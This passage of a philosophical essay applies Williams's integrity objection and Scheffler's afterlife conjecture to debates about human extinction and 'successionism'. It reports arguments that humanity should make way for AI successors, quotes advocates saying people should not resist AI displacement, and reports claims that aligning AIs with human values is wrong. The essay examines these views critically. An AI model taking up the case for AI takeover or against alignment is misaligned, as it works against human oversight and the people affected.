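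This seems to be the right test, and it is more demanding than anything Williams says. He says group loyalties can give people energy and a sense that their lives are rich and particular. But this is just as true of Vernon and his friends, and Williams acknowledges the lies and violence that often go with such loyalties.

### The observer who takes in all suffering

Many utilitarians, including Singer, imagine an Ideal Observer who knows about all the suffering in the world and feels it all equally. People sympathize less with those who are far away or who belong to another nation or species, and the observer is supposed to show sympathy without this bias.

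Williams first asks what such an observer could tell us to do. Animals cause much of the suffering of other animals, so if we should reduce suffering wherever we find it, it seems we should stop foxes from eating rabbits. Utilitarians usually reply that we have better uses for our time. Williams finds this reply pallid and thinks the whole idea is crazy, but Grau quotes the philosopher Jeff McMahan, who is inclined to think we have reason to desire the extinction of all carnivorous species.

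Williams then asks what it would be like to take on every creature's suffering at once, even for a few seconds, and calls it "an unendurable nightmare". He thinks anyone who got an adequate idea of it and acted on it would annihilate the planet, and then any other planets with as much suffering.

Singer and Savulescu both object that Williams has left out happiness. An observer who also felt every creature's pleasures would want to destroy the world only if the suffering outweighed them. Singer says only an extreme pessimist would expect that. According to Grau, Williams knew that Singer counted happiness but thought his own point applied to every version of the observer. Somebody who felt every torture now going on would get little comfort from also feeling the joy of every wedding. Grau compares this to the scene in *The Brothers Karamazov* in which Ivan asks his brother whether he would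 torture one baby to death to make humanity happy, and his brother says no.

Grau is probably right about how the observer would feel, but those feelings are a poor guide to whether the world would be better off destroyed. A doctor in a burns unit who felt all her patients' pain might want it to stop whatever the consequences, but nobody would conclude that she ought to kill them. Utilitarians can leave out the observer's feelings and just add up the benefits and harms, as Smart does. Williams's argument works much better against those who present the observer as an improved version of ordinary human sympathy. He says that our inability to care equally about all the suffering in the world is a condition of our sanity, not a prejudice, and it would be odd to call a change in our sympathy an improvement if it would drive any sympathetic person mad.

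### What the aliens propose

No other species has yet been able to argue with us, but Williams imagines intelligent visitors who can. He thinks some cases are easy. If the aliens want to eat us, it would be crazy to debate their rights, and we should defend ourselves. The case is also fairly easy if they want to help us in ways that we recognise as help.

A harder case involves aliens whose faces seem to be seething with worms. They turn out to be quite benevolent and just want to live "rather closely with us". They may also want to make the world more disgusting by our standards.

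Williams spends more time on aliens who are moderately good-looking, extremely benevolent and reasonable, and much better than we are at running peaceable societies. They have found that they need to run these societies, and that too much cultural autonomy or assertion of one's own species makes a society unstable. So they will painlessly rid us of our prejudices and, as far as necessary, of some of our cultural and other peculiarities. At this stage they do not plan to kill anyone.

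Later he supposes that these aliens might know our history well enough to see that nothing will ever cure us of our prejudices, and that our region of space cannot improve "until we are removed". He doesn't say how they would remove us. He also doesn't say that they want the earth for themselves, or that wise aliens would necessarily reach this conclusion.

Human beings split into collaborators and resisters over the proposals. The resisters' slogan is "Defend humanity", and Williams insists that this is an ethical appeal, like a Basque separatist's appeal to Basque loyalty. He thinks people already act on loyalty to their species whenever they give someone special consideration for being human. They have never had to state this loyalty explicitly, because no other creature on earth can invoke loyalty to its own species in reply.

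The collaborators appeal to principles that any rational being could share. Williams points out that these principles might not tell two very different species how to live together, in which case the species could sign a non-aggression pact and keep their distance. But if they do have to live together, the shared principles may not protect our prejudices, or even require the aliens to tolerate them. The collaborators should then agree to give up those prejudices. And if the aliens decide that humans cannot be reformed, the collaborators may have to agree to our removal too. If they hesitate, they cannot be sure that their hesitation isn't another self-serving prejudice. Williams thinks "Which side are you on?" is then the only question left to ask.

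### From George's project to humanity

As in 1973, Williams objects to asking people to judge what they are most attached to from a standpoint outside their own lives. The collaborators' position also depends on the forecast, as the utilitarian advice to Nora depended on the size of the clinic. If the aliens said they had made an error and humans would improve after all, a collaborator would have to change sides, even if she felt the same about humanity.

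But Williams gives a different answer for humanity than he gave for George. George can say that opposing chemical weapons is part of what his life is about, but hardly anyone could say that humanity is part of what their life is about. A plumber who has never thought about his species could still join the resistance, and he might explain that these are his people. Williams here relies on loyalty and identity, which people can have without making them a project.

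This makes the argument available to far more people, but it also brings back the problem of Vernon, who could ask his white neighbours which side they were on. The obvious difference is that Vernon is attacking other people, whereas the resisters are defending themselves. That is a good reason to support the resisters, but it has little to do with species. In 1973, Williams imagined a majority that wanted to remove a harmless minority. A foreigner with no ties to either group could see that removing the minority was wrong. If removing humanity would be wrong in the same way, a decent alien could see that too, and the resisters could appeal to her sense of justice.

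Savulescu also argues that even if morality required people to give way, self-interest might make it rational for them to refuse, as it might for a soldier to desert. Grau objects that this changes the subject, because Williams asked whether someone who believes in universal principles could *morally* justify resisting. Self-interest also wouldn't give everyone a reason to resist. Suppose the aliens offer to spare an astronaut who has no family, and to give her a comfortable home among them, if she tells them where the resisters are hiding. She has nothing to gain by refusing, yet many people would call her a traitor if she accepted. They would be appealing to the kind of loyalty Williams has in mind, though part of what makes her act wrong is that it would help to get people killed, which would be wrong for an alien too.

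Loyalty is easier to isolate when the aliens only want to change us. If they removed nothing but racial hatred, most of Vernon's neighbours would probably thank them. But if they removed our songs and jokes because these made us hard to manage, people might reasonably resist, even though nobody would get hurt and everyone would be calmer afterwards. Pugh and colleagues discuss a defence of such resistance that does not depend on loyalty alone. The philosopher G. A. Cohen thought we should be biased towards keeping valuable things that already exist, even when we could replace them with something better. On this view, we might refuse to demolish the Great Pyramid to make room for a finer one. Cohen thought we had reason to preserve human beings because they are valuable creatures, and a further reason because "they are us". But he allowed that a large enough improvement could outweigh these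 reasons, in which case people might have to stop resisting.

### Singer's answer

Singer thinks it far-fetched that a fair-minded and well-informed judge could ever find that removing humanity was the only way to avoid much greater injustice and misery. But if that were true, he says, we should reject our tribal instincts and answer Williams's question with "I'm on the side that does what is right". Savulescu wavers, according to Grau, but he also says that we might have reason to save or create vastly superior lives rather than continue the human line.

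Singer accepts the conclusion that Williams expected people to find off-putting. Grau thinks the two sides have fundamentally different sensibilities and doubts that argument will ever fully settle the matter.

Williams cannot dismiss Singer just by denying that the universe has a point of view. Singer can reply that his concern about misery is a human concern which he has extended to other creatures, and Williams agrees that people have reason to extend their sympathies in this way. The resisters are also speaking only for themselves. Without a cosmic judge, nobody can say that either the resisters or the collaborators are mistaken about how important humans are.

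The collaborators also have to trust the aliens. Williams stipulates that the aliens are benevolent and farsighted, but people who met them could judge this only by what the aliens did and said. People who have called another group incapable of reform have often been wrong, and have often wanted its land. George had good reason to check what the older chemist told him before taking a job. Humanity would have far more reason to check the aliens' forecast, but might have no way to do so. This uncertainty is a strong practical reason to resist, and Singer could accept it without any loyalty to his species.

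### Beings we had made

Williams does not say whether his argument would cover beings made by humans. The aliens in *The Human Prejudice* all come from space, and he never mentions artificial minds. Pugh and colleagues note that he does not directly discuss radical human enhancement either. They expect he would have disliked it, because he warns that hopes of improving ourselves can come close to self-hatred. They reply, sensibly, that people who want to improve themselves need not hate what they are now.

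Savulescu had already extended the dispute in this direction. *Human Enhancement Ethics*, the introduction he and the philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote to the book containing his chapter, presents his reply to Williams as part of a discussion of enhancements that might make people "post-human".

Most of Williams's argument does not depend on the aliens' origin. If beings made in a laboratory could reason with us, ran peaceable societies and thought that humanity should be removed, humans would divide over the proposal in much the same way. Those who resisted could still say "Defend humanity", unless the everyday idea of a human being had expanded to include these beings.

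Unlike aliens, AI successors would be beings we had made. We would be responsible for their existence, and perhaps for the faults in their judgement, so we would owe them more than we owe strangers, as parents owe their daughter more than they owe a lodger. We would also have more reason to doubt their impartiality, because somebody would have chosen their values. If a company built a panel of judges that ruled that the company's rivals should close, the rivals would want to know how the company had designed it.

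Beings we had made might also have more in common with us than the aliens do. Williams imagines collaborators who share some moral principles with the aliens and little else. Beings who had learned from human books and conversation might share our jokes and some of our prejudices. They might even feel loyal to humanity, and some might join the resistance.

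## A world that ends after our deaths, and the projects people share

The resisters in Williams's story are loyal to their species, but they do not claim that humanity is trying to achieve anything. Loyalty alone is not enough to support his 1973 objection. Anyone who makes that objection on humanity's behalf has to identify commitments that would end with humanity and say who holds them.

In his lectures *The Afterlife*, Scheffler (2012) asked what people would lose if nobody came after them. He published the lectures the next year as *Death and the Afterlife*. By "afterlife" he means only that other people go on living after we die. He does not believe that people survive their own deaths.

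### The asteroid and the last generation

Suppose you learn that you will live a normal lifespan, but that an asteroid will destroy the earth thirty days after you die. Scheffler thinks most people would be appalled. He thinks few would be indifferent just because they would already be dead, and few would weigh the good consequences against the bad, though the collision would end all torture and oppression as well as all friendship and joy. He infers that we care about more than our own experiences, and about more than getting the best consequences.

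Part of the horror is that the asteroid would kill our families and friends. To exclude this, Scheffler turns to P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men* (1992), in which nobody has had a baby for over twenty-five years, but everyone alive can still reach old age. People sink into apathy anyway, and the British government opens pornography shops to keep up their interest in sex.

Scheffler's argument does not depend on every detail of the novel. His "afterlife conjecture" is that people in such a world would lose confidence in the value of many of their activities, see less reason to pursue them and stop caring about them. Cancer research is an obvious example, because a cure may be far off and most of the cure's value would come from helping many people over a long time. He expects the same of political reform, books written for future readers, and efforts to keep a tradition or a nation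 going. More tentatively, he suggests that even reading a novel or eating an excellent meal might lose some of its appeal, because we may think of a good life as having a place in a chain of generations.

He makes some exceptions. People would still want relief from severe pain, and friendship would probably keep much of its importance. The asteroid also wouldn't affect the point of putting a hotel on a Monopoly board, which never had a purpose outside the game.

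Scheffler argues that we are less selfish than we might think. Everyone now alive will be dead before very long, yet we don't treat this as a catastrophe. In the infertile world, people live as long as we do, and the only difference is that nobody new is born. If we would find that catastrophic, then in some respects the existence of strangers who have not been born matters more to us than our own survival.

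### How much would really lose its point?

Scheffler accepts the seemingly obvious point that nobody will work for a cure that can never arrive. But he thinks we should be more surprised that people work cheerfully for cures they do not expect to live to see. The research would seem pointless to them if everyone else were gone, even though the prospect of their own deaths does not make it seem so.

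A more cynical explanation is that the last generation would grow old with nobody to nurse or feed them. They might do less for their own parents because they expected this, and their parents might do less for theirs, until all of society was worse off. Scheffler replies by supposing that well-programmed robots would look after the last people in comfort. He finds it incredible that they could then face the end of humanity as calmly as people now face their own deaths. Others might say that the shock comes from disappointed expectations, and that people who had always known they were the last would mind no more than we mind being mortal. Scheffler thinks it at least as likely that such people would lack confidence in their activities from the start. This disagreement seems hard to settle, since both sides are guessing how hypothetical people would react.

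Wolf and Frankfurt, who commented on the lectures, doubted that the damage would be as widespread as Scheffler supposed. Frankfurt thought people could go on caring about whatever they value for its own sake. Gray (2017), in *Scheffler's "Afterlife Conjecture" is Not That Compelling*, similarly argues that both scenarios might leave much value and meaning intact. For example, four friends who play Schubert together on Thursdays would still have the music and one another.

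Even if people did lose heart, they might be making a mistake. Scheffler distinguishes two claims. The first is that our confidence in the value of our activities depends on there being later people, and the second is that the value itself depends on them. He points out that we seem to believe the second claim too, since we would not expect a drug that made us falsely believe in a human future to make our work worthwhile again. He imagines a historian who loses confidence in his planned research on Bulgarian military history, and is tempted to say that the man has discovered something about its value. But people with depression also lose confidence in their work, and their friends do not usually think they have discovered anything about its value.

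Scheffler's argument is much stronger for projects that later people have to finish. Agnes is a mason on a cathedral that her predecessors began 150 years ago and that will take another 150 years to build. She has turned down better-paid work to stay, and the building is a large part of what her life is about. She has always known that she will never see the spire, which does not trouble her much. But if nobody is born after her, the walls she is building will never support a roof.

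### Many separate projects

On the simplest account, the projects people share are just many individual projects like Agnes's, each of which needs someone to carry it on. It is easy to say who holds these projects, because Agnes can decide and act as George can, and could resign. Her attachment to the cathedral is a commitment in Williams's sense, and perhaps a ground project too. Scheffler adds that people often pursue such projects through traditions, which have far greater resources than any one person for preserving what their members value. Agnes may see herself as looking after the cathedral for masons she will never meet.

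But the asteroid will ruin Agnes's project as an earthquake might, without anyone asking her to do anything. Williams objected to the demand that people set aside their commitments, and he never said that everything that ruins a commitment attacks someone's integrity. Suppose instead that every country is voting on a proposal that people stop having children, because other animals would gain more from our absence than we would lose. A utilitarian who accepts that estimate will tell Agnes to vote for the proposal and to count her cathedral as one satisfaction among billions, and she can then object just as George did.

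Agnes's brother Tom cannot raise the integrity objection. His life centres on his older husband and the garden they have made together, and he does not much mind what happens to the garden after they die. On this account, only people with projects like Agnes's can raise the objection. There may be a great many of them, but they do not speak for Tom, and they can object without mentioning humanity.

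In *A good exit*, Handfield argues that the main reasons for prolonging the species will be of this partial kind, arising from the attachments and projects of the last few generations. He expects the impartial reasons to favour hastening the end eventually, which would leave our descendants with a difficult and possibly tragic conflict. This is George's conflict on a much larger scale, but it would arise only if the last generations had such projects. If they were all like Tom, nothing in this account would count against letting the species end, and Agnes would have no say in the decision because she would be long dead.

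### Unfinished business

Bennett (1978), in *On maximizing happiness*, wanted humanity to continue, though he did not think that the happiness possible people would enjoy gives us any reason to create them. Knutzen (2023), in *Unfinished Business*, quotes him as feeling that "it would be a shame if the story stopped soon", partly because it includes unfinished long-term endeavours. Bennett regarded this as a personal preference, but Knutzen tries to show that it could be a reason for other people too.

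Knutzen's main example is science. Its goal is the systematic comprehension of nature, and people can get closer to it. He thinks art has no such goal, so we can want it to continue, but it would make no sense to want people to complete it. Picasso is supposed to have said, after visiting the cave paintings at Lascaux, that we have learned nothing in twelve thousand years. Knutzen calls the value of keeping something going perpetuation-value, and the value of getting closer to a worthwhile goal progress-value. A lover of tradition might be happy for masons to go on carving stone forever, but Knutzen would want them to finish the spire. He thinks Scheffler's account is mainly about perpetuation-value, because it starts from people's wish to preserve what they already value, and a culture that never changed again could satisfy that wish.

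He does not think having started something is a reason to finish it, since the goal has to be worth reaching. But he thinks a goal can be worth reaching even if it makes no one happier. If future physicists found a single theory of all the physical forces and nobody was better off as a result, he would still think their discovery made the human future more meaningful.

Knutzen uses "humanity's business" as a convenient label for all human business of the right kind. He grants that science has historically belonged to a privileged few, who sometimes pursued it at the expense of other people's projects. He also denies that humanity must be a being with its own moral status. He imagines a relay race that lasts several lifetimes. A runner can want her team to win without believing that the team is anything over and above its members, and the early runners share in the victory even though they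 never see it.

This explains how people can share an achievement, but not who could decide to abandon it. A chapter of clergy governs Agnes's cathedral and can borrow money, dismiss masons and sell land. Suppose a developer offers to pay for a hospital if he can turn the half-built nave into shops. The chapter has to answer him, as Nora had to answer the casino owner. It may have something like a commitment, because it exists to build the cathedral and would have little left to do if it sold the site. But if its members were bored with the building and refused the offer only because their statutes required it, the chapter would have a goal but no conviction, while Agnes, who has the conviction, isn't a member.

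Humanity has no governing body like a cathedral's chapter, so nobody can accept or refuse an offer on its behalf, or decide for it that science is dispensable. Its membership is also unclear. In *'Humanity'*, Finneron-Burns cites a dictionary that defines the word as the collective of all living human beings. That definition excludes both the dead masons who dug the cathedral's foundations and the unborn ones who will build its spire. A football club can outlive all its players, but only because it has rules about who may act for it.

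Progress-value is also hard to use against a utilitarian in the way Williams used commitments. Knutzen says that it doesn't matter which people carry science forward, or whether any particular person finds the work meaningful. A consequentialist can therefore add progress to the list of things that make an outcome good. She might say that a finished cathedral is worth a great deal, apart from anyone's enjoyment of it, and still advise the cathedral's chapter to give it up for a hospital worth slightly more. Knutzen accepts that people could trade meaning against welfare. Humanity's unfinished business could therefore be extremely valuable without being anybody's commitment. This is no criticism of Knutzen's account, which he offers as part of an explanation of why extinction would be bad. Bennett's original remark, in which he spoke only for himself, is closer to Williams.

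Masny (2025), in *Meaningful Lives and Meaningful Futures*, brings the idea even closer to ordinary calculations of good and bad outcomes. He starts from Wolf's view that a person's life has meaning when they care about a worthwhile project and actively engage in it, and asks what would follow if humanity's history could be meaningful in the same way.

Knutzen had said that the reason he gave for continuing would no longer apply once people finished their important business. Masny answers that some meaningful projects never finish. His example is the Sagrada Família in Barcelona, whose construction began more than 140 years ago. The church can be completed, but it is only one product of an endless project of making art. Masny also thinks that people who had never begun any such project would still have a reason to begin one, just as a woman who drifts through life has a reason to take up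 a project.

Knutzen also thought that his view, unlike one that adds up happy lives, gave history a deep importance. Masny disagrees. He compares a future in which people complete science in fifty years with one in which they take five thousand, with equal numbers taking part with equal devotion. He thinks the two are equally meaningful if nothing else differs. Similarly, a cathedral could take twenty masons 300 years or 600 masons ten years, which is 6,000 years of work either way. Agnes might well object that continuing what her great-grandfather started means a great deal to her, but that is a fact about her life, and Masny is asking about the meaning of the whole history.

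Wolf's requirement that a project be worthwhile excludes Harold's pursuit of approval, which counts as a commitment under Williams's definition. But she also requires people to care about the project, and humanity as a whole doesn't care about anything in the way a person does. Knutzen suggests in a footnote that it may suffice if enough individuals find a collective project meaningful. If so, the commitments belong to those individuals, as they did on the first account.

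### Debts to the dead

Kaczmarek and Beard (2019), in *Human Extinction and Our Obligations to the Past*, argue that even if everyone alive agreed to end humanity, doing so would wrong the dead, many of whom gave up their lives, health or livelihoods for the sake of later generations. Some philosophers believe that an act can be wrong only if it wrongs somebody, and if the dead are left out, it might seem that nobody would have a complaint.

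Kaczmarek and Beard argue from the case of Jeff, who needs a new liver through no fault of his own. Michael, a stranger with no duty to help, gives Jeff part of his liver, which shortens Michael's life by ten years. Jeff then drinks heavily and dies of cirrhosis four months later. He seems to have wronged Michael by wasting the gift. Kaczmarek and Beard's principle is that if someone makes a great sacrifice that duty does not require, and reasonably judges that it will enable others to achieve a greater good, those others wrong that person if they fail to promote that good. So if Agnes's great-grandfather Hugh gave up his farm to work unpaid on the foundations, the people who now abandon the cathedral may be wronging Hugh.

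Finneron-Burns (2021), in *Human Extinction and Moral Worthwhileness*, doubts that the dead have entrusted us with anything, because trust requires an agreement. If I give my neighbours a million dollars hoping they will set up a college fund for their children, and they spend it on a new kitchen, she thinks they have not betrayed my trust. Kaczmarek and Beard reply in *Do We Owe the Past a Future?* that the neighbours do betray it, but may be justified in doing so. The neighbours may badly want a different life, and Kaczmarek and Beard allow them an agent-centred prerogative of the kind Scheffler defended.

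They also limit what the dead can ask of us. Nobody can oblige others to sacrifice more than she did, and our obligations to the past should broadly fit our own long-term interests and our idea of a good life. If Agnes would have to give up more than Hugh did, she may leave. But they think a sacrifice can be more or less worthwhile, not just worthwhile or wasted. The masons could make Hugh's more worthwhile by finishing the nave, even if nobody ever built the spire.

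Finneron-Burns also objects that Kaczmarek and Beard assume people can benefit from being brought into existence, which many of their opponents might deny. Kaczmarek and Beard admit the assumption but think it is reasonable. We are grateful to Stanislav Petrov and Vasili Arkhipov, who helped prevent a nuclear war by disobeying orders during false alarms. Many of us would never have been born after such a war, so we cannot be grateful for being better off than we would otherwise have been. Kaczmarek and Beard claim that we owe it to the dead to make good use of what they gave up, not that we owe it to possible people to create them.

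On this account, the project was Hugh's, and he can no longer decide or do anything. He can't release Agnes from her debt, though he might have been glad to if he had lived to see how the bishop spent the money. Kaczmarek and Beard say that people who make such sacrifices expect us to respond to moral reasons, not to their wishes. This seems to mean that we would honour Hugh better by building a hospital on the same site if it would do much more good. He would then have passed on a duty to do good with his gift, and the cathedral would matter only while it was the best way of doing so.

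A person can have a duty of this kind without being committed to the project. Tom, like Agnes, is Hugh's great-grandchild and may owe him just as much, but he finds the cathedral ugly. If he had to leave his garden to carry stone, he would have a complaint much like the one Williams made for George, because he would have to serve another man's project, in this case a dead man's. He would probably be exempt under Kaczmarek and Beard's limits. Agnes is fulfilling the same duty, but she would go on building even if she found out that Hugh had been a drunk who never lifted a stone.

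## Humanity asked to make way for AI successors

Some philosophers and computer scientists think humanity should one day leave the world to artificial minds, a view now often called successionism. *Artificial Intelligence and Human Nature*, a critical essay in The New Atlantis, opens with a passage in which the roboticist Hans Moravec described a future where humanity's "own artificial progeny" had usurped it. In *After The Humans Are Gone*, Eric Dietrich argued that the best thing that could happen to life on earth, including human beings, would be for us to build intelligent machines and then bring about our own extinction.

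### Shiller's argument

The philosopher Derek Shiller argues in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017) that humanity should make way for AI successors. He assumes we will be able to make artificial minds that resemble ours in every morally relevant way, so that they could fall in love or write novels. He also assumes we could leave out many human faults, such as cruelty, ageing and desires that nobody can fulfil. We have these faults because evolution favoured our ancestors' survival rather than their well-being.

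Shiller's main moral premise is that we should make future generations much better off whenever we would give up little by comparison, even if this changes who will exist. He defends it from a more widely accepted claim, that it is wrong to enrich ourselves by warming the planet even if the people who suffer from the heat would never have been born under a different policy. This must be wrong because we should not choose a future with less well-being over one with more, since those people would not otherwise have existed and so are not made worse off. He thinks it is then hard to explain why we must avoid the worse future but need not choose the better one.

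Shiller thinks we should engineer the extinction of the human race once we can design artificial creatures that have much better lives than ours and take fewer resources to sustain. He would have us devote the land, energy and effort that sustain human lives to them instead. He rules out force and suicide, and he doesn't want to stop anyone from having children. Each generation could have fewer children than the one before, and the last humans would have their artificial progeny for company. He claims only that replacing ourselves is "the good and decent thing for us to do as a species", and he leaves open whether it would be wrong to refuse.

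Some people will say we should improve ourselves instead. Shiller replies that it will probably be easier to start afresh than to repair bodies that weren't designed for it, and that improved humans would still need a lot of food and space. Others will say struggle and imperfection give life its depth. He answers that we could give artificial creatures whatever limits were good for them, including gambling problems or bad luck in love. As for diversity, he thinks artificial creatures could vary more than people do, and that we could keep a token number of humans in small communities.

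This last suggestion treats human beings as a species to be conserved. A woman who had spent her life teaching her grandmother's language to the children of her valley would take little comfort in hearing that a few thousand humans would survive somewhere. Shiller's premise requires only comparatively small sacrifices, and he thinks replacement could meet this condition if the last people lived in relative comfort. But she might live comfortably to ninety and still lose most of what she had worked for. Shiller knows that people are attached to their species, but he finds no strong justification for this and compares it to biases in favour of one's own sex or race.

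### Sutton, Faggella and the newer advocates

Richard Sutton, a computer scientist known for his work on reinforcement learning, in which machines learn by trial and error, thinks that either AI or people augmented by AI will inevitably take over. In Patel's interview *Richard Sutton*, he argues that no government or organisation gives humanity a single point of view, that researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works and won't stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent things will gain resources and power over time.

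Sutton admits that this could turn out badly, but he encourages people to think positively about it. He asks them to step aside from being human and take "the point of view of the universe", from which they would see the arrival of designed minds as one of the great stages in its history, like the formation of stars and the beginning of life. In his 2026 talk *The future of AI*, Sutton said that people should embrace AI "with courage, pride, and a sense of adventure". Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman* quotes his earlier remark that AIs may "displace us from existence", and that we should not resist.

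The entrepreneur Daniel Faggella sets a higher standard for a successor. He calls an artificial intelligence worthy if it is so powerful and wise that you would "gladly prefer" that it, rather than humanity, decide the future of life. Wired reported in 2025 on a symposium he held in San Francisco for about a hundred guests. The astronomer Martin Rees discussed the subject on Faggella's podcast, in an episode Faggella titled *If They're Conscious, We Should Step Aside*. *The people who want AI to replace humanity* describes another successionist gathering, whose guests included people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. It reports that some advocates think it wrong even to align AIs with human values, because AIs could become our moral superiors.

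If you would gladly prefer the successor, handing over the future expresses your own convictions, and you are in much the same position as Ruth, the nurse who had built her life on doing the most good. But Faggella's definition does not cover what to do about people who would not be glad.

Forethought, a research organisation, has published a more cautious case for handing over to AIs that pursue what is good. In response to the worry that the result would be alien to human values, the piece argues that the future will probably be far from ideal without a handover and that human values will change a great deal in any case. It also suggests that people could make a deal in which present values governed nearby space and the AIs used distant space to produce as much value as possible.

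### Critics who prefer their own kind

In *Why I am not a successionist*, Nina Panickssery agrees with successionists that it would be hard to justify a definition of value that required biological humans. She objects to succession because she prefers her own kind, much as she prefers her family to strangers with similar traits. She would not choose to sterilise or kill her relatives so that smarter, kinder and happier people could replace them. She complains that successionists deny this preference altogether.

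Panickssery accepts very gradual improvement of humanity if each generation descends from the one before and is endorsed by it, as in our evolution from chimps. She contrasts this with a story in which chimps raise llamas for meat. The llamas become intelligent and morally good, peacefully sterilise the chimps and take over the planet. She might even accept a very fast computer simulation of human evolution, but only if it fully simulated every life along the way, because she values her children for more than their capacity to produce grandchildren.

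These examples get some of their force from the sterilising and killing, which Shiller forbids. A couple who adopted when they could have had a baby would be closer to what he proposes, and few people would think they had betrayed their family. We might feel differently if every couple in a village adopted because an expert had told them that the village's children were worse than others.

One reader answered Panickssery by admitting to a hardwired urge to hurt opponents, and to working hard to sideline it. Vernon raised the same difficulty, that a preference can be deep and natural without being decent. But Panickssery does not claim that everyone must share her preferences. In the discussion under her post, she says it would be odd to tell other people to prefer her family to their own. She does expect them to agree that everyone may prefer their own family, and to want the species to continue.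 This is close to Williams's claim that human beings are important to us, whether or not they are important to the universe.

*Alignment and succession* defends a similar view more combatively. It claims that you may have goals "just because you have them", without justifying them in objective language, and that you may defend your own slice of the universe. A reader asked what would follow if the essay had "proved" that a future with individual humans in power was more optimal. This is a fair question for anyone who defends loyalty by listing its benefits, as Juan did when defending his marriage.

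Jan Kulveit's *The Memetics of AI Successionism* suggests that people might find the view attractive because AI progress and its dangers are painful to think about, and an ideology that presents replacement as desirable, heroic or inevitable relieves the pain. That may well be true of some successionists, but it doesn't show that their view is false, since true beliefs can also be comforting. Successionists can likewise explain away their critics' attachment to humanity, since evolution would have made us fond of our own kind whether or not we deserved it.

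### A hundred and sixty to one

Suppose the world can support either 10 billion people with a welfare of 50 each or a trillion artificial minds with a welfare of 80 each. The people's total welfare is 500 billion and the minds' is 80 trillion, 160 times as much. Agnes's cathedral, Tom's garden and all other human satisfactions would together count for no more than the satisfactions of 6.25 billion of the minds.

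Scheffler's prerogative allows a person to give their own losses extra weight. If humanity could do the same, it could refuse to make way only if it counted its own losses at least 160 times over. The same multiplier would let Jim refuse to shoot, and leave nineteen more people to die, if shooting would be as bad for him as losing about 12% of a life, or six years for a man with fifty years ahead of him.

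The number of minds matters much more here than how happy they are, because there are a hundred times as many minds as people and each is only 1.6 times as well off as a person. Someone who cared only about average welfare would put the ratio at 1.6 to 1, and someone who thinks nobody loses anything by never existing will say that the minds lose nothing from a refusal. Shiller wants his argument to work for people with different views about this, so he does not rely on total welfare. But he considers it extreme to think that we owe little to future generations.

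Even an argument for preserving humanity can support replacing it. *Human Extinction and AI* (Lavazza and Vilaça 2024) describes a dispute over the philosopher Richard Kraut's claim that we should perpetuate humanity because of the great benefits of human life. His critic Murphy found this ironic, because if benefits are the reason to continue, we may have a reason to let humanity end once we can give our descendants greater benefits by moving them away from human nature.

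The ratio of 160 to 1 is also based on the assumption that people and artificial minds cannot share resources. Suppose 10 billion people could live just as well on 1% of the resources. The other 99% would support 990 billion minds, and total welfare would be 79.7 trillion instead of 80 trillion. The last 1% would support 10 billion more minds with a total welfare of 800 billion, so a multiplier of only 1.6 would be enough for people to keep it. This is why the deal that Forethought describes is attractive. A strict utilitarian would still tell the people to leave, because the additional minds' welfare of 800 billion is more than the people's 500 billion.

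The prerogative is meant for individuals, but it protects them even less. Rosa wants a child, who would have a welfare of 50. The same resources could support a hundred artificial minds with a total welfare of 8,000. If going without a child would cost Rosa 5 units of welfare, the net gain to others would be 7,950, and she would need a multiplier of 1,590 to justify having the child. Even if she could count the child's welfare as her own, she would need a multiplier of about 145. Shiller tries to make replacement gentle so that people lose little, but the less each person loses, the larger the multiplier they need to be allowed to refuse.

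### Who is asked to do what

Neither Shiller nor Panickssery mentions Williams. Other philosophers, including Savulescu, Grau, and Pugh and colleagues, have brought him into debates about replacing or transforming humanity, but they discuss his aliens rather than George and Jim. The full title of Truthdig's essay includes "Which Side Are You On?", the question Williams thought the aliens would leave us with. The comparisons below between the 1973 objection and the case for AI successors extend Williams's argument beyond what he or these writers wrote.

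Williams's 1973 objection applies only when a theory requires someone to set a commitment aside. Shiller addresses us "as a species", but, as Sutton's first premise implies, nobody can answer on humanity's behalf. Only individuals and institutions can answer, and Shiller says individuals may decide for themselves whether to have children.

So whether the objection applies depends on what particular people are asked to do. Few of us will ever have the chance to build an artificial mind. An engineer who had spent her life making machines that help disabled people live at home might object, much as George did, if her employer told her to design humanity's replacement instead, but an engineer who shared Faggella's hopes would have no such objection.

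A proposal to hand over power concerns many more people. Sutton replies that most of humanity has never had much influence over nation states or atom bombs. That is true, but some people have built their lives on the little influence they have. A woman who has organised her town's tenants for thirty years might keep her home and her friends under wise machines but have nothing left to organise. A utilitarian would count this as a loss to her and compare it with the gain from better government. She might reply that she had been trying to help her neighbours govern themselves, not to get the best government.

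The objection applies most directly to Rosa. Scripter's example of a desire that can keep a person going was the wish to see a child grow up, and raising a family may be the main purpose of Rosa's life. A utilitarian tells her to regard this as a loss of 5 against a gain of 7,950. If George can complain that the calculation treats his deepest commitment as dispensable, Rosa can make the same complaint.

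One difference from Jim's case strengthens Rosa's complaint. The captain already had his plans when Jim walked into the square, but the artificial minds that would displace Rosa's child do not exist yet, and somebody still has to decide what they will want. If their designers found a way to double each mind's welfare, the utilitarian case against her having a child would become twice as strong, although nothing in her life had changed. Williams complained that other people's projects determine what a utilitarian must do. In Rosa's case, those projects would belong to minds that people created partly because the minds' satisfaction would count for so much.

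Shiller can reply that Rosa remains free to have her child. But he would still think it good and decent of her not to, and that she should try to set aside her bias towards her own species when she considers his argument. Williams would object to telling her to see her wish for a child this way. But his objection would not give her a right to have one if other people lose out as a result, any more than it gives George a right to leave his family in difficulties. She would have to argue separately that minds nobody has made are not yet people who can lose out.

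Explaining why it would be wrong to kill Rosa doesn't require a theory of integrity. Tom, who has no projects that will outlast him, would have just as strong a complaint against being killed.

### Replaced without being asked

Perhaps AI successors will displace people without anyone asking them to make way. Suppose a company builds artificial minds that earn more than any human worker and buy up most of the land, so Rosa can no longer afford to raise a child. She has lost what she most wanted, but nobody has told her to think of it as dispensable. As with the asteroid, something external has ruined her project.

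The company may still have wronged Rosa. It has taken a huge risk with other people's lives without their consent, and has perhaps broken laws they passed to protect themselves. These complaints are at least as serious as the integrity objection, and Tom and Rosa can both make them. They would also apply to a company that took the same risk to build ordinary machines.

Sutton seems to accept part of this, since he tells Patel that any change should be voluntary rather than imposed. This is hard to reconcile with his claim that succession is inevitable. If it will happen whatever people want, somebody will impose it on those who do not want it.

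If succession were inevitable, telling people not to resist could not affect whether it happened, but it could affect how many people got hurt on the way and how people felt. Sutton himself says we can choose to regard AIs as offspring whose achievements we celebrate or to be horrified that they are not us.

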